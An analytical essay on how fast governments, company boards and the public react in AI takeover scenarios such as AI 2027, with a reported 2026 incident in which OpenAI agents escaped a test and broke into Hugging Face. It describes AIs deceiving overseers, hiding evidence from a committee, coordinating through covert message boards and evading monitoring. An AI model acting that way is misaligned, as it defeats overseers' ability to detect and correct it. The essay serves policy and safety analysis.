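# How fast governments, boards and the public react in AI takeover stories

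## How the stories work and what counts as a reaction time

An AI takeover story is a dated narrative in which artificial intelligence systems escape human control and gain decisive power. The genre borders on science fiction, though its best-known recent example was presented as a forecast. It begins in the present and dates each development until it is clear who, or what, controls the future. A writer who dates events has to decide how quickly people react, which someone making a general argument about AI risk can avoid. If a dangerous system appears in September, the writer has to decide whether the company's board learns of it that month, whether the president acts before Christmas and whether a law comes in time to matter.

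The most detailed of these stories is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, published the scenario and described it on its *About Us* page as its first major release.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever firm leads the field, and its fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain focuses on building AI systems that are good at AI research, and it uses each one to help build the next. Its progress accelerates, while most of the public and much of the government know only its older products. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, outperforms every human researcher. It is also misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenBrain's staff find worrying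 signs but no proof, and DeepCent is two months behind. After a leak to the press, a new Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI systems later kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee holds back, and humans keep control.

### Why the authors write month by month

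Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next. They threw the draft away and started again many times. Each period covers several months in 2025 and 2026, and a single month from January 2027, when AI research in the story begins to speed up sharply.

The AI Futures Project's essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues for working this way, urging people with policy proposals to write out a plausible story in which the proposal helps. It gives an example from the group's drafting of a later scenario. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. They then saw that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not yet exist, so they added an emergency programme to develop it earlier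 in the story. A proposal that simply called for a treaty could have missed this timing problem.

The AI Futures Project lists several drawbacks of the method. A scenario follows a single path. Its writers cannot comfortably say that the government nationalises the industry "with 38% probability", so readers cannot tell which dates the writers would defend and which they picked to keep the plot moving. Writers and readers also tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. A reaction time taken from a story is therefore a single guess without error bars. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the AI progress they place in 2027 could plausibly run up to about five times faster or slower, but that range does not cover how quickly a president or a committee acts.

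The two endings also differ as evidence of what the authors expect. They wrote the race ending first, as the course that seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. Institutions in that ending had to perform well enough for the story to end well, so their speed is weaker evidence of how fast the authors expect real institutions to react.

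### Why the plot depends on institutions

Some scenario writers leave out institutional reactions on purpose. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five possible futures without any policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five year-by-year storylines, with decision points for policymakers and two endings each. A yearly storyline can show that a government acted, but it can hardly show whether the reaction took two weeks or six months.

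A takeover story needs the finer scale because someone has to stop the AI or fail to. In *AI 2027*, very few people are in a position to stop it. OpenBrain keeps on good terms with the White House because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". A footnote rules out Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president, and too far out of the loop. Competing American companies call for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but too late. OpenBrain's own leaders could stop, and the safety team asks them to, but they fear handing the lead to China. That so few people could change the outcome is a strong claim about American politics, and a reader who thinks Congress or the courts could move faster than the footnote suggests has a reason to doubt the plot from February 2027 onwards.

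The endings diverge at a single committee vote, which goes 6–4 one way or the other. The committee has to vote while it can still make a difference, but if it votes early, it has less evidence. In the story, the evidence against Agent-4 is still circumstantial when the members hear it.

### Three lags

Economists have long had terms for delays in government action, because a government that responds to a recession too late can make matters worse. Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) divides the delay into three parts: the time between the need for action and the recognition of that need, the time between recognition and action, and the time between the action and its effects. The delay in responding to a dangerous AI system can be divided the same way.

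- **Recognition lag** is the time from the trigger, the event or disclosure that starts the clock, until the institution knows of it and believes it.
- **Decision lag** is the time from belief to a formal decision.
- **Implementation lag** is the time from the decision to its effect on what AI developers do.

Reaction time is the sum of the three:

reaction time = recognition lag + decision lag + implementation lag

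Suppose the handle of a new kettle snaps and boiling water scalds a customer, who writes to the manufacturer on 1 March. The complaints department assumes the accident is a one-off. More letters arrive, an engineer reproduces the fault, and by 21 March the managers accept that the design is bad. They argue about the cost and vote for a recall on 31 March. By 14 April the shops have taken the kettle off their shelves. Recognition took 20 days, the decision 10 and implementation 14, so the reaction time is 44 days.

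A reaction time depends on which events start and stop the clock. If a newspaper first reports the scalding on 28 March and a reader starts counting there, the company seems to have decided in three days. If the clock stops only when the kettles are out of people's kitchens, rather than off the shelves, 44 days is far too short. In *AI 2027*, institutions learn of the problem at different times. OpenBrain's leadership learns of it from an internal memo in September 2027, and the public learns of it only when the memo leaks in October. A single figure for how fast "society" reacted would mix these two starting points.

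The lags can differ enormously in length. Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, a chapter of an economics textbook, gives the example of the American recession that began in July 1990. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee noticed the slowdown only in late October, about three months on, but such a committee can put a decision into effect almost at once. Tax policy is much slower after the problem is known. Advisers proposed a tax cut to John F. Kennedy in 1960 to end that year's recession; he recommended one to Congress in 1962, and Congress passed it in 1964, three years after the recession was over. (The textbook uses "implementation lag" in one passage for the wait before a law passes and in another for the wait after it. In the definitions above, the wait before is part of the decision lag.)

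A recognition lag can be negative. Friedman allowed that this could happen if officials forecast trouble accurately, though he had a low opinion of forecasters. In an apparent example from the textbook, the Federal Reserve began easing in September 2007, three months before the next recession started.

Preparation can shorten the decision lag too. Friedman preferred taxes and benefits that adjust automatically in a downturn, because nobody then has to notice the downturn or vote on it. The closest equivalent in *AI 2027* is an August 2027 agreement between officials and OpenBrain on an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anything suspicious turns up, though they still debate what to do when something does.

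### Visible and effective responses

Institutions often act quickly in ways that have no bearing on the problem. A visible response is an act that outsiders can see, such as a hearing, a subpoena or a statement of concern. An effective response changes what AI developers do, so that they halt a training run, withdraw a system from use or give up computing power. Either may come first, and years can separate them. Lumen Learning describes a division of the US Department of Energy, created early in 2007 to approve loan guarantees for energy-saving industrial projects. Two years later it had not approved any applications. The government's reaction time would be much longer if measured to the first loan than to the creation of the office.

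The leak in *AI 2027* prompts many visible responses, including subpoenas from Congress and European summits that demand a pause, but none of them stops any work at OpenBrain. In the slowdown ending, the first effective response is technical. The company locks the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate.

In the race ending, OpenBrain announces extra safety measures after the vote to continue, and it carries some out, including a little retraining. The warning signs go away, but the misalignment stays. This case is awkward because the response was small and failed, but it still counts as effective, since "effective" here means only that the developers changed what they were doing. It is useful to ask separately whether the change was enough, because a fast institution that does the wrong thing has a different fault from a slow one.

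### Setting story time against historical time

A month sounds short for a government to create an oversight body, but the impression is worth little until there is something to compare it with. The simplest comparison is a ratio:

story-to-history ratio = time the step takes in the story ÷ time the same step took in the historical case

A ratio below 1 means the story's institution is faster than the historical one, and a ratio above 1 means it is slower. If a fictional legislature passes a law one month after a scandal, and a real one took ten months after a comparable scandal, the ratio is 0.1. Neither result shows the author is wrong, because an AI emergency might frighten people into moving faster than they ever have, or be so hard to understand that they move more slowly.

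*AI 2027* is told in monthly entries, so two events in the same entry could be a day or four weeks apart. Any ratio calculated from that gap is therefore a range.

The choice of historical cases can determine the result, so each case has to involve the same kind of step as the one in the story. Friedman observed that the time between recognition and action depends largely on the kind of action, and the contrast between interest rates and the Kennedy tax cut supports this. A committee vote should therefore be compared with other votes by small bodies, and a new law with other new laws. Visible responses should also be compared with visible responses, because dividing the time to a fictional subpoena by the time to a real statute would make any story look far too fast.

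The case also needs a trigger with a date. Slow-building problems often lack one, so the historical reaction time can be almost any length, depending on the starting point someone picks.

Each kind of step should have at least one case in which little or nothing followed. People remember crises mostly because something happened afterwards, so a list drawn from memory leans towards fast reactions. This makes the historical times too short and the ratios too high, so a hurried story looks normal. A case without a response still gives a lower bound on the reaction time. If no law came within five years, the historical time is more than five years, and the ratio for a story in which the law takes a month is below one sixtieth.

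### The pace of the AI

In these stories, AI research speeds up while institutions take as long as before to make decisions. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with a progress multiplier, the number of times faster algorithmic research runs with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, but it covers only improvements in methods, which they estimate make up about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power. It is also a relative speed, so a high multiplier brings researchers sooner to the point where further improvements become hard to find. In the story it rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 50 by September 2027. If a committee takes a month to decide at that later date, the system it is deciding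 about may have changed a great deal before the vote.

The decision window is the period in which a human decision can still change the outcome of the story. An institution's speed by historical standards doesn't determine whether it acts in time. In the race ending, the window closes at about December 2027, described as "probably" the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. That date is less firm than it looks. Humans could still likely switch off Agent-5, the successor that Agent-4 designed, at that point, but they see no reason to. Agent-5 has worked out which evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop and makes sure the committee never sees it, so the recognition lag has no end.

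## Institutional reactions in AI 2027 and other takeover stories

The American government first deals with OpenBrain as a customer. In late 2026 the Department of Defense quietly hires the company for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and the procurement process make it slow to put the AI to use. Kokotajlo and colleagues have the department sign an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of government contract. They chose it to be specific and aren't confident that it is the most likely arrangement. The White House later makes many of its demands by adding terms to this contract, and it creates the Oversight Committee the same way, without new legislation.

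### The theft of Agent-2

In January 2027 OpenBrain limits knowledge of its new system, Agent-2, to a small circle that includes 50 government officials. Fifteen work at the White House, and the rest come from the Departments of Defense and Energy, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the government's AI Safety Institute. AI 2027 includes nobody from Congress or the courts in this count, which fits its view that both are too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain.

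OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to officials in February. AI climbs from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, below whichever crisis is under way. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, which would give the government ownership or operating control, and a staffer writes the president a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalisation. The president defers to advisers from the technology industry, who tell him that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He decides quickly, within weeks of a briefing, to put off major action and add security requirements to the defence contract.

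The new requirements come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run a copy. A monitoring system detects an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders alert the White House. This is probably the shortest recognition lag in the story. By the end of the month, military and intelligence staff have joined OpenBrain's security team and the president has authorised cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has already cut its main AI site off from outside networks.

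Fixing the weakness behind the theft takes much longer. In May the defence contract gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to obtain a security clearance. One spy still goes undetected until August, when the government catches that person by wiretapping employees. Since the theft, DeepCent has learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The reaction time is weeks if measured from the theft to the arrival of soldiers at OpenBrain's offices, but five to seven months if measured until the secrets stop leaking.

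The clearances protect the government better against China, but they also make it less likely that anyone will warn it about a misaligned AI. A few employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because of fears that they might become whistleblowers.

### Warnings in the summer

Several institutions receive warnings between May and August 2027 and do little with them. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean release to outside customers, so the British learn nothing about the systems it runs in-house until August. The White House then gives useful information and limited access to Agent-3 to its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. It wants to build goodwill in case of a conflict with China.

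In July OpenBrain prepares to sell Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model, and gives outside evaluators a week to test it. One of them retrains it on biological weapons data and finds that it seems alarmingly good at guiding amateurs in making such weapons. The government believes that terrorists who got hold of the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. OpenBrain releases the product anyway, reassured that users can't easily trick the model into helping them while it runs on the company's own servers. AI 2027 doesn't describe the evaluators or the government delaying the launch, so there is no reaction time to measure for this warning.

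The president's circle is also slow to grasp how fast research is moving. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research in January, but officials find it easy to dismiss a two- or threefold speed-up, as if the company had just hired good personal assistants. By August the multiplier is 25, and "the reality of the intelligence explosion hits the White House". Even with briefings, the White House takes about seven months to recognise what is happening, and Congress and the public are not briefed.

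Once alarmed, officials take many steps within the month. They tighten restrictions on chip exports to China and order OpenBrain to cut more of its internet connections. They offer job training and unemployment insurance to a public that dislikes AI. They also draw up contingency plans. One relies on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law that lets the president prioritise and direct some private production for national defence. The government could use it to give OpenBrain the data centres of trailing companies, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Another plan, from the Pentagon, covers physical attacks on Chinese data centres. Only a much smaller group of officials considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and most of their colleagues think this unlikely. China is interested in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats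 fail.

### October 2027

When the safety team's memo about Agent-4 circulates in September, OpenBrain's leaders hold tense meetings without deciding anything. OpenBrain's board of directors plays no part. AI 2027 mentions the board only once, to say that the company's human staff now follow what the AIs are doing about as well as the board follows the company.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*, and the reaction speeds up. The public is furious, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify the anger. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the safety team, and many legislators call stopping AI their top priority. Foreign allies discover that they have been looking at obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and hold summits to demand a pause,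 with India, Israel, Russia and China joining in. One American in five names AI as the country's most important problem.

The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. Then, before the committee has heard the case against Agent-4, the White House tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and is now under proper oversight. When the worried researchers present their case, other researchers and executives argue for carrying on. The chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes extra safety training and monitoring so that work can continue at almost full speed. The committee votes before the end of October.

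All of this happens within thirty-one days, including several rounds of international diplomacy. The response looks less hurried when measured from earlier events. The committee appears one to three months after the August alarm, and seven to nine months after the first talk of nationalisation in February. In AI 2027, the White House was already nervous before the leak because AI progress had repeatedly surprised it over the past year. It was also worried about jobs and about one private company becoming too powerful. The leak seems to have pushed the government to take more control, as it had wanted to for some time.

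Congress, by contrast, starts from almost nothing. Its subpoenas come as quickly as any of the president's actions, but AI 2027 never describes a resulting hearing or a law that restrains OpenBrain.

### When the committee votes to continue

In the race ending, six of the ten Oversight Committee members vote to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain keeps ignoring the safety team's urgent memos. In November it deploys Agent-5 internally "after some debate". The committee is delighted with Agent-5, and OpenBrain gives it more freedom to work on power plants, new products, lobbying, weapons research and cyberattacks, while keeping the existing monitoring in place.

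China makes its most serious offer that same month, proposing unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary with their own case that the AIs are misaligned. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop when America is winning. He nods, apparently deciding during the conversation, and the race continues.

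These institutions react in time, at least at first, but make the wrong choice. The committee votes in October, when humans still have until about December to take back control. The president has a second chance in November and makes the same choice. Faster institutions would have made the same bad decisions sooner, unless the extra time had also produced better evidence.

In its November entry, *AI 2027* says the committee decided things were probably fine "months ago", although the committee was only created in October. The two entries can be at most 60 days apart, from 1 October to 30 November, and a gap that long would leave no time for the leak and the backlash before the vote. Similarly, in April OpenBrain understands Agent-3 better "after months of testing", although it built Agent-3 in March. Perhaps Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved events between drafts, or perhaps they were just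 writing loosely. If they pictured a committee that had been settled for several months, the events of October are less frantic than their date suggests. For this reason alone, a reaction time taken from *AI 2027* could easily be wrong by a month.

Later in the story, officials act quickly mainly when they hand power to AI. In 2028 American generals put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines faster than ever before, but still at an "excruciatingly slow" pace.

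### When the committee votes to slow down

Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the slowdown ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. In that ending, public pressure and their own fears of misalignment persuade two committee members to change sides, and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. The backlash is therefore the only outside reaction to the leak that has much effect on OpenBrain, and it works through an unelected committee.

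After locking Agent-4's shared memory, OpenBrain keeps the system running under closer watch. It then vets and brings in several dozen outside specialists in alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Only about ten people in the secret project had substantial experience with alignment, so the newcomers increase its expertise fivefold. They are also less prone to groupthink. They find enough evidence to convince the company's leaders, who shut Agent-4 down. AI 2027 adds that it would have been "far more than enough evidence for most people".

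By the end of October the company has also trained a replacement, Safer-1, which is easier to supervise and much less capable. The leak, the backlash, the new committee, its vote, the vetting, the investigation, the shutdown and the new model all fall in one month. The vetting is remarkably fast compared with the spring, when OpenBrain's own employees had two months to get their clearances. The shutdown works at once because Agent-4 doesn't resist, which Kokotajlo has since called a flaw in this ending.

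OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and the president responds in November. He negotiates with the heads of the rival American companies, who agree to what AI 2027 calls "soft nationalization" in return for a place in the project. He then uses the DPA to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This step was already in the August plan. AI 2027 says there that it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives fought back, but that the government could perhaps buy them off. In November the government does so. The executives bring no lawsuits and accept token payments for their computers, so the speed of this reaction depends on the consent of the people who lose by it.

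The Oversight Committee grows to between 10 and 20 members, half technology executives and half officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AIs should behave. Congress approves a few payments for workers who have lost their jobs to AI, much like those made during the COVID pandemic. In 2028, an opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AIs. The vice president answers that Congress would be much too slow, and the public mostly accepts this.

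Diplomacy is even slower. In December 2027, Chinese leaders want a mutual slowdown badly enough to consider war. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but their governments choose none of them. Neither side wants to appear to give in. They agree on a treaty in July 2028, six to eight months later, and replacing enough computer chips to enforce it takes several more months.

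The institutions in this ending react in time to prevent a takeover but are not very cautious afterwards. In April 2028 some researchers beg for more time to check a new superintelligent system, but OpenBrain presses on, with DeepCent close behind. AI 2027 also warns readers not to take the ending as a recommendation.

### A somewhat more competent government

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the crisis with three American companies nearly level in the lead. Its author wrote it during a training programme for AI safety researchers, with Kokotajlo and Lifland closely involved. One of the assumptions he changes from *AI 2027* is that the government "reacts somewhat more competently". The government's speed is therefore partly assumed, though he thinks the events are what would most likely follow from his assumptions.

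The difference begins with an accident in May or June 2027, when a hospital network lets an AI called Neuro-2 update software for dispensing medicines and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. The developer, NeuroMorph, finds that Neuro-2 knew of the risk and told nobody, and it withdraws the product immediately. Protests break out in several states. The White House places more federal staff at the AI companies, and Congress passes a bill requiring the companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their best models for security tests. Congress also authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

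All this takes less than two months, but Congress had been debating the bill for a long time, so the deaths shorten only the last stage of its passage. The author thinks they also prepare the government for the next crisis, because the unemployment and the hospital deaths "wake up" society before the evidence about Agent-4 comes out.

A whistleblower leaks the memo on 10 October. Under outside pressure, OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory without waiting for a committee vote. The president orders Agent-4 and a rival system, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment under the Department of Energy's supervision. The tests take a week, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. The official assessment rates Agent-4 "more likely than not to be misaligned". The president orders OpenBrain to shut it down before the end of the month, at most three weeks after the leak. In early November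 he uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elara-3's developer, Elaris Labs, and sets up an Oversight Committee.

The president here acts on weaker evidence than OpenBrain's leaders demand in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which explains much of his government's speed. He also decides alone and the committee comes afterward, whereas in *AI 2027* it comes before the decision about Agent-4.

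The shutdown comes too late to contain Agent-4. China already has a copy by the time the memo leaks, and no American official knows this. Even if the president had ordered the shutdown on the morning the newspaper came out, it would have been too late. Only people at OpenBrain, where the memo had circulated since the end of September, could have acted in time, and they would have had about ten days at most.

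Agent-4 publishes its weights on 5 November. By the end of the month, Washington has threatened trade restrictions against governments that run it and offered 15% of US AI computing power to those that accept inspections. Close allies receive limited votes on the Oversight Committee. More than a dozen countries refuse the deal and start using Agent-4. On 4 December, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and by the end of the year the United States and China have signed a treaty to halt AI research. Washington has been funding better inspection technology since late October, but the technology isn't ready, so inspectors enforce the halt by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

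Humanity survives, but it must give up three-quarters of the resources in space to the misaligned AIs. Its institutions react too late to keep control of Agent-4, but they can still bargain with it. In comments published with the story, Kokotajlo calls the pattern "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but adds that similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises.

### A wise president by stipulation

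The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, in July 2026 as a recommendation for what governments should do. In the scenario, "decisive action" by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the delay begins. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some writing to the new scenario. In the late 2020s, several "Mythos moments", presumably named after Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos, convince the American government that it is losing control of events. A "wise statesman president" proposes that America and China regulate AI jointly, and China agrees. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the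 scenario, describe the result as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions.

Alexander says that America is wise here "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. The president's decision is therefore not evidence of how a real president would act. China's agreement is meant as a forecast, and the authors spent much of their effort justifying it. They reason that China shares America's fears about AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

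The institutions react in time because the authors chose this, but the schedule still limits how slow they could be. Alexander estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. Superintelligence is due in 2030, so a government that wanted the equipment working first would have to order it by 2028 or 2029. A later decision could still work if the two countries shut down most of their data centres in the meantime, as they do in the story about competing AIs.

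Alexander also argues that America and China should get what they want from the Plan A agreement within a decade or two, because arms control treaties can fall apart and China might hide about 1.5% of its chips, enough to build something dangerous after more than ten years. The two governments therefore let AI improve under supervision in the early 2030s instead of simply stopping it and waiting. They pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, so that these systems can help solve alignment.

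The American government never takes over the AI companies, which continue to train models. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement found this implausible because presidential candidates in the scenario try out "increasingly dramatic ideas" about AI, and taking over the companies would go further than any of them. In both the slowdown ending and the story about competing AIs, the government uses the Defense Production Act within weeks of the crisis.

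### The reaction times compared

The table gives the time from each trigger to the reaction. Where a story gives only the month of an event, the figure is the longest gap the dates allow, or a range.

| Story | Trigger | Reaction | Time taken | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, before the vote | Officials see Agent-2, February 2027 | President declines to nationalise OpenBrain and adds contract terms | Under 1 month | Stricter security, too late to prevent the theft |
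| | China steals Agent-2, February | White House puts security staff into OpenBrain | Under 1 month | Closer government control of security |
| | China steals Agent-2, February | Government catches the last spy | 5–7 months | Secrets stop leaking to China |
| | Evaluators find Agent-3-mini dangerous, July | None | No end point | Release goes ahead |
| | Memo circulates, September | Company leaders meet without deciding | No decision before the leak | None |
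| | Memo leaks, October | Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders hold summits | Under 1 month | None |
| | Memo leaks, October | White House creates the Oversight Committee, which votes | Under 1 month | Differs between the endings |
| Race ending | China offers a pause, November | President refuses | Under 1 month | Race continues |
| Slowdown ending | Committee votes to slow down, October | OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and shuts down Agent-4 | Under 1 month | Best system goes out of use |
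| | OpenBrain loses its lead, October–November | President uses the DPA | Under 2 months | Five rival projects close |
| | China seeks a mutual slowdown, December | Treaty, July 2028 | 6–8 months | Both countries start replacing chips |
| Competing AIs | Four hospital deaths, May–June 2027 | Congress passes a long-debated bill | Under 2 months | Companies must submit models for testing |
| | Memo leaks, 10 October | President orders the shutdown of Agent-4 | 3 weeks at most | Agent-4 stops running at OpenBrain |
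| | Memo leaks, 10 October | President uses the DPA and creates a committee | 3–5 weeks | OpenBrain loses most of its computing power |
| | Drone strike, 4 December | Treaty | Under 4 weeks | Most AI data centres shut down in January |
| *AI 2040* | Repeated scares, late 2020s | Joint regulation with China | Some time before 2030 | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 |

Most of the quick reactions that change what developers do come from a president or a company using powers they already have. The president can amend a contract, sign an executive order or invoke the DPA without asking Congress. The slow reactions require new agreements with people who may refuse, such as a treaty with China. The hospital bill fits the pattern because its supporters had done most of the work before anybody died.

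The four-week treaty is an exception because humans didn't negotiate most of it. Elara-3 persuades American leaders to make a deal, settles the terms with Agent-4 and China's AI, and reports back to the White House. AIs also shorten the October tests, running in a week a programme that human researchers would have needed months just to design. According to Astral Codex Ten, the hope in *AI 2040* is that trustworthy AI forecasters will give voters and politicians the will to adopt ambitious policies. The governments in these stories catch up with AI partly by relying on it, and whether that helps depends on which AI they consult. In the race ending, officials with access to Agent-5 consult it for hours a day, and by mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations.

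## Company boards and oversight committees

In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee can stop Agent-4 only after someone creates the committee, its members learn what the company knows and agree on what to do, and OpenBrain's managers carry out the decision. A supervising body can complete most of these steps and still fail at the last one. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023 and had agreed to take him back by the following Tuesday night.

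### Creating a committee

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the White House can create the committee quickly because it only has to amend its defence contract with OpenBrain, as it has done before. An amendment needs only the consent of the two parties, while a new law needs majorities in both houses of Congress, and a new agency also needs a budget and staff. The committee seats several government employees beside the existing company leaders.

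The drawback is that OpenBrain has to agree, and customers don't normally get a vote on which systems their supplier's researchers use. If the managers signed the amendment and then ignored a vote, the obvious penalty would be for the government to stop buying from OpenBrain, but a government racing China could hardly do that. The committee's authority therefore depends largely on the threat of something harsher, such as nationalisation.

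The American government set up a similar body just as informally in 1945. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, briefed President Truman fully on the atomic bomb on 25 April, thirteen days after Truman took office. According to Stimson's diary, Truman approved a committee on 2 May to advise on the bomb. Its members first met on 9 May, two weeks after the briefing. They included officials from the War, Navy and State Departments, a personal representative of the president and the scientists who ran wartime research. Stimson called it the Interim Committee because he expected Congress to create a permanent body later. Congress did so in the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, fifteen months after the committee began work.

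OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Jan Leike publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. Leike had just resigned as co-leader of its research on controlling very capable AI. OpenAI didn't present the committee as a response to him, so eleven days is only a guess at its reaction time. Chief executive Sam Altman was one of the committee's four original members, so he was helping to review his own company's safeguards.

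Both bodies formed within about two weeks, and neither needed a new law. By that standard, a committee that appears in the same month as a leak is not hurried.

### What the members know

Committee members mostly know what managers choose to tell them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee relies for information on OpenBrain's managers, who are themselves losing track of their AIs.

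Bad news can also get lost well before it reaches a board, as it did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, while the company was testing how well its AI agents could hack, some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report trace the events back to May. Agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a program meant only to supply them with software packages. By 26 May some had also used it to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both behaviours.

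On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. A week later the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory, and OpenAI took it offline. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. They fixed the security holes they could see. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents were back on the internet.

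The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, as Fortune (2026) reported, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere only after a separate alarm on 19 July. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned on 20 July that it already had. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

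The break-in was discovered nine days after it began and disclosed after ten. The behaviour had first been seen in late May, about 55 days before it was recognised. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the delay to signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the company has conceded that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenBrain does much better. Its safety researchers go from odd test results to a memo to tense meetings with the leadership, all in September 2027. They have the advantage of looking for misalignment, whereas the people at OpenAI who handled the outage were looking for a security fault. Even so, the real case suggests that the passage of findings from researchers to the chief executive, which readers hardly notice, may be the quickest part of the story's reaction.

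Outside reviewers can help a committee check what managers tell it, but managers often decide what the reviewers see. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked for an independent analysis from two nonprofits: METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. That range leaves out the sightings in May and the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which are the events a board would most need to understand.

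Access has improved since then, but it is still limited. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, though employees may not share some information, including the designs of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* also covers a pilot in which OpenAI let METR and Redwood researchers assess its safety systems from the inside. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. The reviewers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

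Boards can also bypass management by hearing from employees, but this may be getting harder. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the early autumn, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it was not punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers deny any wrongdoing. On 8 October they published an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among other bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), which draws on press reports. They warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, the committee will hear less from staff, whether or not the firings were justified.

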